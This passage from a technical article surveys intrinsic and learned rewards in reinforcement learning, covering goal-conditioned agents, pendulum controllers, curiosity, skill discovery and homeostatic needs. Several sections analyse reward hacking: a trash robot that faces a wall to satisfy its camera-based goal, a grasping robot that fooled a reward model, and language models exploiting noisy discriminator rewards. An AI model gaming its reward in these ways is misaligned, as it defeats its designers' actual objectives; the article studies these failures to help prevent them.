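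Early in training, most attempts miss their goals, but a technique called hindsight experience replay lets the agent learn from them. If the agent aims for one cell and ends up in another, the program can relabel the attempt as a successful way to reach the second cell. The agents trained on four relabelled goals for every original one.

Åström and colleagues compared three ways of selecting goals. The first picks them uniformly at random. The second favours cells the agent has rarely visited, giving each a weight of 1/(p + 0.01)², where p is the share of all steps the agent has spent there. A cell with 1 percent of the steps has a weight of 2,500, so the program picks it 25 times as often as a cell with 9 percent, which has a weight of 100. The third favours goals that the agent reaches at an intermediate rate, 90 percent of the time in one environment and 75 percent in the other two. The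 second and third methods also pick a random goal 10 percent of the time, so that the agent does not get stuck practising a small set of goals.

The baseline was a deep Q-network (a standard learner that estimates Q-values with a neural network) trained on each environment's external reward. The goal-choosing agents used the same kind of learner without that reward.

| Environment | Training steps | Result without external reward, compared with the baseline |
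|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 2 million | Settled on the best route slightly sooner |
| Frozen Lake | 1 million | Took two to three times as long to reach a similar score; one selection method did worse |
| Pathological Mountain Car | 10 million | Reached the harder hill sooner, but neither learner reached it consistently |

In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid of 48 cells, ten of which are a cliff. The external reward is −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. The goal-choosing agent did not receive the penalty for falling, and it fell more often early in training. It still learned the best route, probably because a fall delays it by sending it back to the start. If falling did damage without causing a delay, this training would not teach the agent to avoid it.

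Frozen Lake is a slippery grid where the agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time and slides sideways otherwise, so even a perfect policy cannot reach some cells reliably. The method that favours intermediate success rates performed worst here because it kept choosing goals whose best possible success rate was close to its 75 percent target, even when the agent had nothing left to learn about them. Neither the baseline nor any of the goal-choosing agents reached the best possible average score of about 0.7.

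In Pathological Mountain Car, a car in a valley earns a reward of 500 for reaching the top of a tall hill and 10 for reaching the top of a lower one. The baseline reached the tall hill in two of its eight runs, and in one of those two it learned to do so more consistently. The researchers told the goal-choosing agents to aim for the tall hill, and the agents then reached it only intermittently. This instruction replaced the information that the baseline got from the rewards.

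Another difficulty was that each goal in this environment specifies both a position and a velocity, while the real task is to pass a certain position at any speed. A car that passes it too fast therefore completes the task but misses its goal. Åström and colleagues are working on goals that cover a range of values, which would let a user leave the velocity unspecified.

This method would be hard to apply to the triple pendulum. An attempt ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal, so an agent that started with the pendulum close enough to upright would succeed immediately, without having to keep it balanced. Two of the selection methods also keep statistics on a grid. For the car's two variables, the grid had 10,000 cells, or 100 intervals per variable if it was divided evenly. At that resolution, the pendulum's eight variables would need 10¹⁶ cells.

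In Frozen Lake and Pathological Mountain Car, success on individual goals fluctuated widely during training, even as the average across goals improved or held steady. Randomness in the environment may explain some of this on Frozen Lake's slippery grid, but Pathological Mountain Car is deterministic. Åström and colleagues suggest that the agent may be forgetting what it had learned, or that training is unstable in some other way. A user who needs one particular goal cannot rely on the average. They could test the agent on that goal at intervals and save a copy when it succeeds, but that would use an external measure of success to choose the agent.

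## What the designer still has to specify

The pendulum controller by He and Zhong learns without a score for each push, but an engineer must first decide what it measures, which reading counts as the goal and when an attempt ends. Those decisions provide much of the information that a reward otherwise would.

| Choice | In the pendulum controller | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Position and velocity of the cart, angle and angular velocity of each pole | Nothing outside this list can enter the internal reward |
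| Zero points and units | All eight variables are near zero at the balance point | Fix the posture that a target of zero describes, and how strongly each variable acts on the networks |
| Ultimate goal, U_c | 0 | Sets the value the controller aims for |
| End of a trial | The poles fall, or stay up long enough to count as a success | Defines failure |
| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 | Sets how much a later fall counts against a push made now |
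| Goal network | Nine inputs, 14 hidden units, one output | Limits the reward to functions of the current state and action |

If the engineer left out the cart's position, the goal network could not lower the reward as the cart drifted. The controller might then balance the poles well until the cart hit the end of the track.

The choice of measurement units matters because the networks' response levels off for large inputs. In Ni and He's maze program, each hidden node of the goal network passes its input through the function φ(x) = (1 − e^−x)/(1 + e^−x), which levels off near 1. With a weight of 1, such a node outputs 0.05 for a lean of 0.1 radians, but 0.99 for the same lean expressed as 5.7 degrees. If the lean doubles, the output doubles when the input is in radians but hardly changes when it is in degrees, so with degrees the node barely distinguishes a small lean from a large one. Training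 can compensate by shrinking the weights, but that takes time.

If the controller acts 50 times a second, a penalty one second away is discounted to about 8 percent of its size with γ = 0.95, and to about 61 percent with γ = 0.99. With the lower value, the penalty does little to discourage a push that steadies the poles now but runs the cart off the track a second later.

The goal network's inputs also rule out some objectives. A designer who wanted smooth pushes would have to add the previous push to the inputs, because jerkiness is a difference between two pushes and the network receives only one.

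### The case for a target instead of a score

He and Zhong object that rewards are usually "hand-crafted". Ni and He similarly complained in 2013 that reward functions depend heavily on the application and that a good one is hard to define in general.

To score every action, an engineer has to know how good a half-finished attempt is. With three linked poles, a push that tilts the lowest pole further may steady the upper two, and a carelessly weighted score could discourage it. An engineer who only has to describe the balanced position avoids that mistake. A target is also easier to check than a set of weights, since anyone can see whether the machine is upright and in the middle of the track. If the next machine also has a single resting position, the engineer can keep most of the program and change the inputs.

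A learned internal reward saves the designer less work when the alternative is the simplest external reward, 0 for success and −1 for failure. The designer doesn't have to judge each push for that reward either, only define failure. A program that trains on repeated attempts already needs that definition to determine when to end one attempt and start the next. When it resets a fallen pole, it has all the information that a reward of −1 would give the controller.

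"Without external reward" therefore accurately describes the signals that reach the controller, but the engineer still specifies the task. Instead of writing a formula that scores each step, the engineer chooses the inputs, target and stopping rule.

### A reward of zero for every policy

A target of zero also leaves a gap that an external reward would close. The following check does not come from either paper. It takes the three training errors that Ni and He published for GrHDP, the earlier controller with an external reward, and sets both the external reward r and the target U_c to zero:

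- Goal network: e_g(k) = γs(k) − s(k−1)
- Critic: e_c(k) = γJ(k) − J(k−1) + s(k)
- Actor: e_a(k) = J(k)

If the internal reward s and the value J are zero at every step, all three errors are zero. This is true however well the policy balances the poles, because no term in the equations depends on what the poles do. With no error left to reduce, training stops and the actor keeps its current policy.

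With an external reward of −1 for a fall, zero outputs satisfy the equations only for a policy that never lets the poles fall, and they are correct for that policy. If the poles fall at step 40 and both networks output zero, the goal network's error at that step is −1, and training continues.

The networks can easily produce the zero solution. Since φ(0) = 0 and Ni and He's equations for the goal network have no bias terms, setting its output weights to zero makes s zero for every input. Over a long attempt, zero is the only exact solution. Without r, each output must equal the previous one divided by γ, so with γ = 0.95 an output of 0.01 would have to exceed the network's limit of 1 within about 90 steps.

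Whether training would arrive at zero depends on the direction of the weight changes. Suppose the goal network outputs 0.1 in every state and γ is 0.9. An ordinary critic would lower the older output towards 0.09, and repeated updates would take it to zero. Ni and He's equations instead raise the newer output towards 0.111, and repeated updates would push it up until the output function levels off near 1. A network that started at −0.1 would move towards −1. In each case the reward ends up the same for standing and fallen poles, so the actor cannot learn from it.

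He and Zhong's controller must have avoided a constant internal reward, because it could not have learned from one to balance three poles in 92 percent of its runs. Their equations for the internal reward s and the value V do not explain how, since both equations hold when s and V are zero everywhere. The safeguard must come from the comparison with the goal that is used to train the goal network.

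If the program measures the distance between the state and the target as a sum of squares, recording the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres makes drift count 10,000 times as much. This sum is the quadratic reward that He and Zhong wanted to avoid, with its weights set implicitly by the choice of units.

The program could instead train the goal network to output −1 when the poles fall. This would also rule out the zero solution, but the goal network would in effect deliver the binary external reward.

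Anyone repeating the experiment could test how much the learned reward contributes by freezing the goal network at its random starting weights. If the controller still learned to balance the pendulum, its success would be due to some other part of the program.

### A trash robot that turns to the wall

Even a well-anchored reward can easily describe the wrong task, as He and Zhong's example of a trash-collecting robot shows. Suppose the designer gives the robot a camera and sets the goal as "no trash in view". The internal reward is −1 for each step in which the camera shows trash and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9.

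The robot can clear the room in 20 steps, with some trash in view until the end. Its return is −(1 − 0.9²⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about −8.8. It can also turn to face a bare wall, which takes one step, and stay there for a return of −1.

| Behaviour | Return if the goal is "no trash in view" | Return if the goal is "no trash in the room" |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to the wall and stay there | −1 | −10 |
| Clear the room in 20 steps | −8.8 | −8.8 |
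| Stand still, facing the trash | −10 | −10 |

The designer's mistake was to write a goal about the camera image when the objective concerned the room. The camera works, and the robot has not altered the code that computes the reward. A better learner would find the wall sooner, and no discount factor above zero would make cleaning the better choice, because facing the wall incurs one step of penalty and cleaning incurs 20.

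Changing the goal to "no trash in the room" fixes the ranking, but the robot's own camera cannot measure whether the whole room is free of trash. The designer also has to add a sensor that covers the room, which changes the state as well as the target.

The discount factor can then cause trouble too, because a designer who treats it as a technical setting may unintentionally decide whether the robot cleans at all. Suppose the room takes 40 steps to clear and each step of movement adds an extra penalty of 0.1 for battery use. With γ = 0.9, cleaning returns about −10.8 and standing still returns −10, so the robot does nothing. With γ = 0.99, cleaning returns about −36 and standing still returns −100, so the robot cleans.

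### When a proxy reward is safe to maximise

The reward for an empty camera image is a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the one the designer would use if it were available. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when maximising a proxy can never do harm. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

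J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The definition applies when a change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true one, as happens when the trash robot switches from cleaning to facing the wall.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable with respect to the owner's reward. No choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

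The safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets a higher proxy return than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten (1 versus 0.9), but its true return is lower (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable on that set only when they rank all the policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current step, and policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

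The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can remember the past. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant across policies, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of these two policies throughout. Suppose a third policy has the same true return as a mixture with a 60 percent chance of the best policy, but the same proxy return as a mixture with a 40 percent chance. Switching from this policy to a 50 percent mixture would raise the proxy return and lower the true one, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the two rankings are the same. For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues reach the same result from the fact that a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action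 in each state.

Considering only good policies does not avoid the theorem, which still applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It does not apply to a finite set of policies, for which a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Ni and He's maze controller always moves in the direction with the largest output, apart from some forced exploration, so it comes close to this exception. But according to a plain-language summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, such a proxy can be a tiny alteration of the true reward, so the exception is unlikely to help in practice.

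The goal network's zero solution gives a constant reward, which is unhackable but encourages neither good nor bad behaviour. A potential-based bonus is a more useful safe case because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount and so preserves the ranking of policies.

A learned reward is very unlikely to match the designer's ranking of every policy exactly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend training a policy with such a reward in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. For the pendulum, this means judging the controller by whether the poles stay up, as He and Zhong did, rather than by its internal reward. The theorem doesn't cover the pendulum, because its state is continuous, but continuous variables don't make an inexact reward safer.

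The theorem's definition of hacking counts any badly ranked pair of policies, even if no learner would ever find them, so the theorem does not estimate how often hacking will happen. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it matters little that its reward would undervalue doing so. Experiments give a better idea of the practical risk. In a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

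*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward. It uses the true reward earned by a reference policy, such as an existing controller, as that threshold. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The trash robot's proxy is hackable under this definition too. While an ordinary robot cleans, less trash in view usually means less trash in the room, so the proxy correlates with the true reward. But the policy that maximises the proxy leaves the room dirty and so earns less true reward than the ordinary robot.

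### Learning the reward from people

Designers can also learn a reward from human judgements instead of writing the target themselves. People can compare pairs of attempts, and a reward model learns to give the preferred attempt a higher total reward. Alternatively, someone can demonstrate the task, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain their behaviour.

With both methods, the designer has to find people who understand the task instead of setting a number such as U_c. Few people could demonstrate how to balance three linked poles with one cart, but almost anyone could say which of two recordings shows the steadier attempt. Collecting trash is easy to demonstrate. The designer still chooses the state variables, the discount factor and the network's form, and must also choose who judges, what they see and which attempts they compare.

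If people judge the trash robot from its own camera, they can repeat the original mistake, because a view of a bare wall looks like a clean room. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot with this problem, which was supposed to grasp an object but positioned itself between the camera and the object in a way that fooled the reward model.

The designer also needs to keep collecting judgements as the agent's behaviour changes. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the learned reward and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the learned reward kept rising. A reward model trained only on early attempts may be inaccurate for later behaviour.

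A designer can combine a written reward with later corrections. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this and proves that the policy maximising its repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy, which means the repaired reward is not hackable in the weaker sense used by *Correlated Proxies*. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. For example, if the designer chose a robot that rarely cleans as the reference, a new robot that cleaned just as rarely would satisfy the guarantee.

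## Rewards from a network trained alongside the policy: curiosity and skill discovery

Some designs keep a learned reward up to date by continually training the reward network on the agent's latest experience. The reward then changes as the agent learns, and a mistake in either the reward network or the policy affects the other. Two families of these designs use no human judgements. Curiosity methods reward the agent for events it predicts badly, and skill discovery methods reward it for behaviour that a second network can recognise.

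### Prediction error as reward

The playroom agent of 2004 earned reward for surprising changes in light and sound, but its designers had chosen in advance which changes counted. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) removed the need to choose these events. Its agent predicts the result of every action and receives its prediction error as reward.

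The design needs three networks beside the policy. An encoder, φ, turns each camera image into a short list of numbers called features. A forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. The internal reward is

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) stands for the features of the next state, φ̂(s′) for the forward model's prediction of them, and η for a scaling factor. Suppose η is 1, the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.8) and the actual features are (0.5, 0.4). The reward is (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125. As in the playroom, the reward for a step shrinks as the agent learns to predict it.

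Pathak and colleagues use an inverse model to train the encoder to keep whatever helps identify the agent's action. This filters out details that don't help, such as leaves moving in a breeze. If the agent were instead rewarded for errors in predicting the raw image, it would earn reward indefinitely by watching the leaves, because nobody can predict where each leaf will be.

The inverse model also prevents a failure similar to the goal network's all-zero output. If the encoder produced the same features for every image, the forward model would always be right and the reward would always be zero. But the inverse model could not identify any actions from such features, so training pushes the encoder away from them.

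In a maze from the game Doom, adding this curiosity reward to an external reward of 1 for finding a vest greatly reduced the number of steps of experience the agent needed to learn the task. In Super Mario Bros., the agent received only the curiosity reward and still learned to cross a significant part of the first level.

### Games played without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no external reward, and the researchers used the game score only for evaluation.

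They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. The end-of-game signal therefore carries much of the information in the score, as the end of a pendulum trial does.

The curious agent outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games using the inverse model's features, and in 70 percent using features from an untrained random network. The random network's features stay fixed, which gives the forward model a stable target. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in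 Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

In Breakout, for example, each hit on a brick scores points and leaves a more complicated wall, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so losing earns little curiosity reward. The agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play to earn curiosity reward rather than points.

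Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players through a game with new experiences, so novelty and score tend to rise together. If so, the designers created the link between the internal reward and the score. That link is missing in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where the curious agent did worse than random play. It would probably also be missing for a trash-collecting robot, because tipping over a bin scatters trash in a way that is hard to predict, while a clean floor looks the same every day.

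### A television with a remote control

Prediction error never disappears if the events are random. For a pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 at every step, however long the forward model trains. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore collect reward indefinitely by watching static on a screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

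Burda and colleagues tested a curiosity reward in a nine-room maze that gave an external reward of 1 at the goal. An agent with only the external reward never found the goal, but an agent that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently. Because the external reward was present throughout, the experiment shows that curiosity can distract an agent from a task it is also rewarded for.

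The inverse model's filter does not solve this problem. It can ignore leaves because they provide no information about the agent's action, but a sudden change of picture indicates that the agent pressed the button. Training therefore encourages the encoder to represent the television.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much random observations can reduce exploration. They modified the Mountain Car task and placed external rewards at three random points. In one version, they added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. An agent using inverse-model features visited 90.9 percent of the possible regions without the noise and 12.8 percent with it.

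Burda and colleagues note that a forward model's prediction error can be as high for predictable events as for random ones if the model is too simple or its input leaves out part of the situation.

### Paying for progress instead of error

An older idea is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, because it can't get better at predicting random noise. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure such improvement. Recent designs estimate it with an extra network. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes rewarding learning progress as the refinement that came after rewarding prediction error.

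*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a network to estimate how much error will remain once the forward model has learned all it can about a step. The internal reward is the current error minus that estimate. For 200 random black-and-white pixels, the remaining error is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, so a current error of 7.1 gives a reward of only 0.03. A learnable pattern with a current error of 3 gets a reward of 3, because its error can fall to zero.

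In this design, joint training can correct a wrong estimate. If the estimate for the static is too low, the agent gets too much reward from the static and keeps going back to it. Every visit gives the estimator another example, so its estimate rises until the reward is gone.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid without external reward. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the forward model's average error on the learnable half.

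| Internal reward | Final error, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Prediction error minus estimated remaining error | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true remaining error | 1.74 |

The forward model's error was three times as high with ordinary curiosity as with random moves, because the curious agent soon spent all its time among the random patterns. Measuring progress from a single update also did worse than random moves, because a single measurement is noisy. The new method did nearly as well as the version that knew the true remaining error, but Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested it outside this grid.

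Hou and colleagues had tested a similar reward in larger settings. They train an additional network to predict the error that the previous version of the forward model would have made. The agent's reward is the difference between the logarithms of this predicted error and the current error. In a 3D maze with camera images and no external reward, the agent visited an average of 1,348 of 2,176 possible states across one noise-free and two noisy conditions, 95 more than with the next best method. In Atari games, where the agent also received the game score as an external reward, the method had the best result in four of six comparisons.

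This robustness can come with lower coverage when there is no noise. In Mountain Car, adding the noise reduced the agent's coverage only from 76.5 to 67.0 percent, but four of the six rival methods covered more than 80 percent without noise. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

A perfect measure of learning progress would keep the agent away from noise, but it would reward learning the pattern of a carpet as much as learning to clean it. The reward would also fall to zero once the agent had nothing left to learn, so a designer who wants the floor cleaned every day needs one that lasts longer.

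### Curiosity as a bonus for language models

Recent designs for language models keep an external reward and add curiosity to it. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters to search for better solutions to six mathematical problems and better programs for cleaning up noisy cell data. An automatic evaluator scored every solution. Alongside the language model, a small network learned to predict the model's next internal state from its current state and the token, or piece of text, it had just produced. The prediction error became a bonus or penalty, but only at tokens other than the model's most likely choice.

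The average result over three runs was better than with training on the evaluator's score alone for five of the six mathematical problems, and the same for the sixth. The largest gain was on a problem about Hadamard matrices, where the largest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928.

The comparison somewhat favours curiosity, because Feng and colleagues chose the weight of the bonus for most tasks from a trial on those same tasks. They also do not report the variation between runs. On some tasks in the trial, the largest weight did worse than no curiosity bonus. Their encoder learns only from the prediction error, without an inverse model, so it could in principle reduce the error to zero by giving every state the same features. They acknowledge that the design does not guarantee against this.

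Other designs limit the bonus more directly. *CDE* (2025) caps it at a fraction of the task reward, because a model could otherwise earn reward for surprising but poor answers. *Count Counts* (2025) discards isolated spikes in its exploration bonus and scales down the rest. These safeguards depend on a task reward that can outweigh the bonus.

### A discriminator and a policy that learn from each other

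In skill discovery, an agent learns distinct behaviors without an external reward. At the start of each attempt, the program gives the agent a random label, such as a number from 0 to 127. A second network, the discriminator, guesses the label from where the agent ends up. The agent earns more reward when the discriminator gives the correct label a higher probability. If training works, the agent learns to reach a different destination for each label, which gives it 128 skills in this example.

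At first, the agent ends up in the same few places whatever its label, so the discriminator has no useful differences to learn from. The discriminator's guesses are close to random, so the agent's reward is mostly noise and the agent learns little from it. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied this loop and proposed a change to the reward formula.

The usual formula is logarithmic:

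r_log = log q(y|τ) − log p(y)

Here y is the label, τ is the agent's path, q(y|τ) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct label, and p(y) is the probability of guessing that label by chance, 1/128 in this example. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between label and path, which measures how much the path reveals about the label.

The logarithm is steep near zero, so it magnifies the discriminator's errors when probabilities are low. The table compares a perfect discriminator with one that is wrong by 0.01, using natural logarithms.

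| Correct probability | Discriminator's estimate | Error in logarithmic reward | Error in linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | −0.011 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.011 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.693 | −0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.405 | +0.01 |

Underestimating a probability by 0.01 distorts the logarithmic reward about 60 times as much at 0.02 as at 0.90. At 0.02, equally likely overestimates and underestimates of 0.01 lower the reward by 0.144 on average, so the reward is too low even if the discriminator is right on average. Probabilities are lowest early in training, when the discriminator is also least accurate, and using more labels lowers them further.

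Li and colleagues replace the logarithm with a plain difference, and set any negative result to zero:

r = max(q(y|τ) − p(y), 0)

The reasoning behind clipping is that a path generated for a given label should rarely make that label look less likely than chance, so an estimate below chance is probably the discriminator's mistake. If the agent reaches a new room and the discriminator gives the right label a probability of only 0.001, the logarithmic reward is −2.06, which discourages the agent from returning, while the clipped linear reward is 0.

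A reward that suppresses noise too strongly also suppresses information. Li and colleagues tried the sixth power of the discriminator's probability, which turns 0.5 into 0.016 and so hardly distinguishes a probability of 0.5 from chance. This reward performed worse than the linear one.

### What the clipped linear reward improved

The skill-discovery test used a four-room grid with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach every cell but one, so it could learn at most 103 skills. It mainly explored the first room with a clipped logarithmic reward, but spread across the whole grid and learned far more skills with a clipped linear reward. Clipping alone cannot explain this difference, because it increased the number of skills learned by only about 1.5 with the logarithmic reward, but by about 23 with the linear one.

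The new reward did almost as well as DISDAIN, a 2022 method that trains several discriminators and gives the agent extra reward where they disagree, but Li and colleagues needed only one discriminator. The maps of where the agent went are better evidence than the number of skills, because they calculated that number from the discriminator's own probabilities and it is therefore not an independent check on the discriminator.

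In the two other tasks, the correct answers came from outside the agent. In one, the agent moved a small window over a cluttered image and the discriminator had to classify a digit. In the other, a simulated robot walked around a table to count partly hidden blocks. The clipped linear reward gave the fastest learning and the highest accuracy in both. With the logarithmic reward, the robot tended to stop before it had seen enough.

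In the digit task, Li and colleagues also tested whether noise explained the linear reward's advantage. They replaced the learning discriminator with a fixed one from a fully trained system, which they call "reward hacking", although no agent is exploiting a flaw in the reward. With the fixed discriminator, the linear, logarithmic and accuracy-based rewards performed about equally well, so the linear reward's advantage seems to come from its tolerance of a discriminator that is still learning.

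These experiments used three runs per method. The new formula reduces the noise in the reward but does not directly address the other half of the loop, in which the policy collects uninformative data. If the window stays on an empty part of the image, the discriminator still has to classify a digit that the window has not shown.

Researchers have since found the same instability in language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a discriminator on reasoning from experts and from the model, and warns that an undertrained discriminator gives noisy rewards that the model can exploit. To counter this, it updates the discriminator several times per policy update, keeps old examples in the discriminator's training data, and sets upper and lower limits on the reward.

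*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts a strategy number in the prompt and rewards the language model for text that is more probable given that number than it is on average across all the numbers. Both quantities can be computed exactly from the model's own probabilities, so the method doesn't need to train a separate discriminator. The main method keeps an external reward for correct answers, which also guards against the collapse that can occur when a language model trains only on its own signals. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct rose by about 3 percent for two models, but a third model got worse.

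### Skills that differ but do nothing useful

A discriminator that works perfectly can still reward the wrong behaviour. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that skills that differ only slightly can earn the maximum reward if the discriminator can tell them apart. A four-legged robot could stand still with its knee at 128 slightly different angles, and an accurate discriminator would recognise every one. Because the internal objective is misspecified, reducing noise in the reward would only help the robot find this solution sooner.

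The problem is not visible in the four-room grid because skills there can differ only in where the agent goes. It is common in more complex bodies and environments. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) reports that methods based on mutual information usually favour static skills. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) describes skills that are redundant or confined to a small area when the state has many variables.

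Most remedies add information about which differences matter. According to *SCALAR* (2026), several recent methods reward the distance between skills, measured, for example, in the state space or in a way that favours rare transitions. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* starts from recorded movements and searches for variations on them. The designer has to choose the distance measure or the recordings.

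*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) gives each of several discriminators a different part of the robot's observations, so the designer decides in which respects the skills should differ. It also subtracts handwritten penalties for vertical speed, rolling, pitching and high joint torque. Without these penalties, the discriminators would reward a violent gait as much as a smooth one if they could recognise both equally well.

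## Built-in needs that the agent can reset

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other variables near their ideal levels. The designer builds a homeostatic reward around a few needs, such as a robot's need for charge. Its formula stays fixed, whereas curiosity and skill-discovery rewards change as the agent trains. The agent earns reward when a need falls and loses the same amount when the need rises, so it cannot gain reward overall by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery.

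### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed this reward as a theory of animal behaviour. They describe the state of the body as a list of numbers, h. The drive, D(h), is the distance between that state and the ideal one, and the reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

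r_t = D(h_t) − D(h_(t+1))

An earlier model by Konidaris and Barto used a weighted sum of the drives themselves, according to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021).

Suppose the drive starts at 0.75 and then moves to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The rewards are 0.25, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.65. This is the starting drive minus the final drive, because the levels in between cancel:

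(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

A drive cannot be negative, so no sequence of actions can earn more than D₀ in total. Discounting does not raise this limit. If the final drive is zero, the discounted return is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

and an episode that ends with some drive left earns a little less. Every term after D₀ reduces the return, so the agent does best by bringing the drive down quickly and keeping it down. Keramati and Gutkin prove on this basis that maximising reward and staying close to the ideal state are the same objective, provided γ is below 1. Without discounting, only the first and last states count, and an animal that starved for a week before eating would earn as much as one that ate at once.

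The homeostatic reward closely resembles the potential-based bonus from reward shaping. If the potential is the negative of the drive, the reward equals that bonus minus (1 − γ)D(h_(t+1)), a small penalty at each step for unmet needs.

### The case for bounded rewards

An agent that needs 100 paperclips gains nothing from making a 101st, and may even lose by it, whereas an agent that earns a point for every paperclip always gains by making another. This limit makes bounded objectives appealing for safety, and *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) proposes safety benchmarks built around them. A homeostatic learner was also somewhat cautious in Keramati and Gutkin's simulations. It started 30 units from its ideal state and never strayed more than 40 units away in a million trials, because each step outwards brought a penalty.

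A bound on reward does not limit what an agent will do to secure that reward. An agent that needs exactly 100 paperclips might still build a fortress around them to make sure nobody takes one.

The bound also depends on an accurate measure of relief. In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to work for water by mouth but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. They conclude that the brain estimates relief from taste and smell, which would explain why animals seek saccharine although it has no calories. To model very tasty food, they add a constant T to the reward for each portion. If a portion adds K units of nutrition and the drive is the squared distance from the ideal state, the agent behaves as if the ideal state were T/(2K) units higher, so it overeats. The constant removes the bound on total reward, since every extra portion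 brings another T.

### A reset button in two small worlds

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether the bound protects an agent that can relieve its needs directly. It uses two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent received the homeostatic reward in addition to each task's original external reward, which is 1 − 0.9t/T for success at step t with a time limit of T.

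The agent had three needs, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

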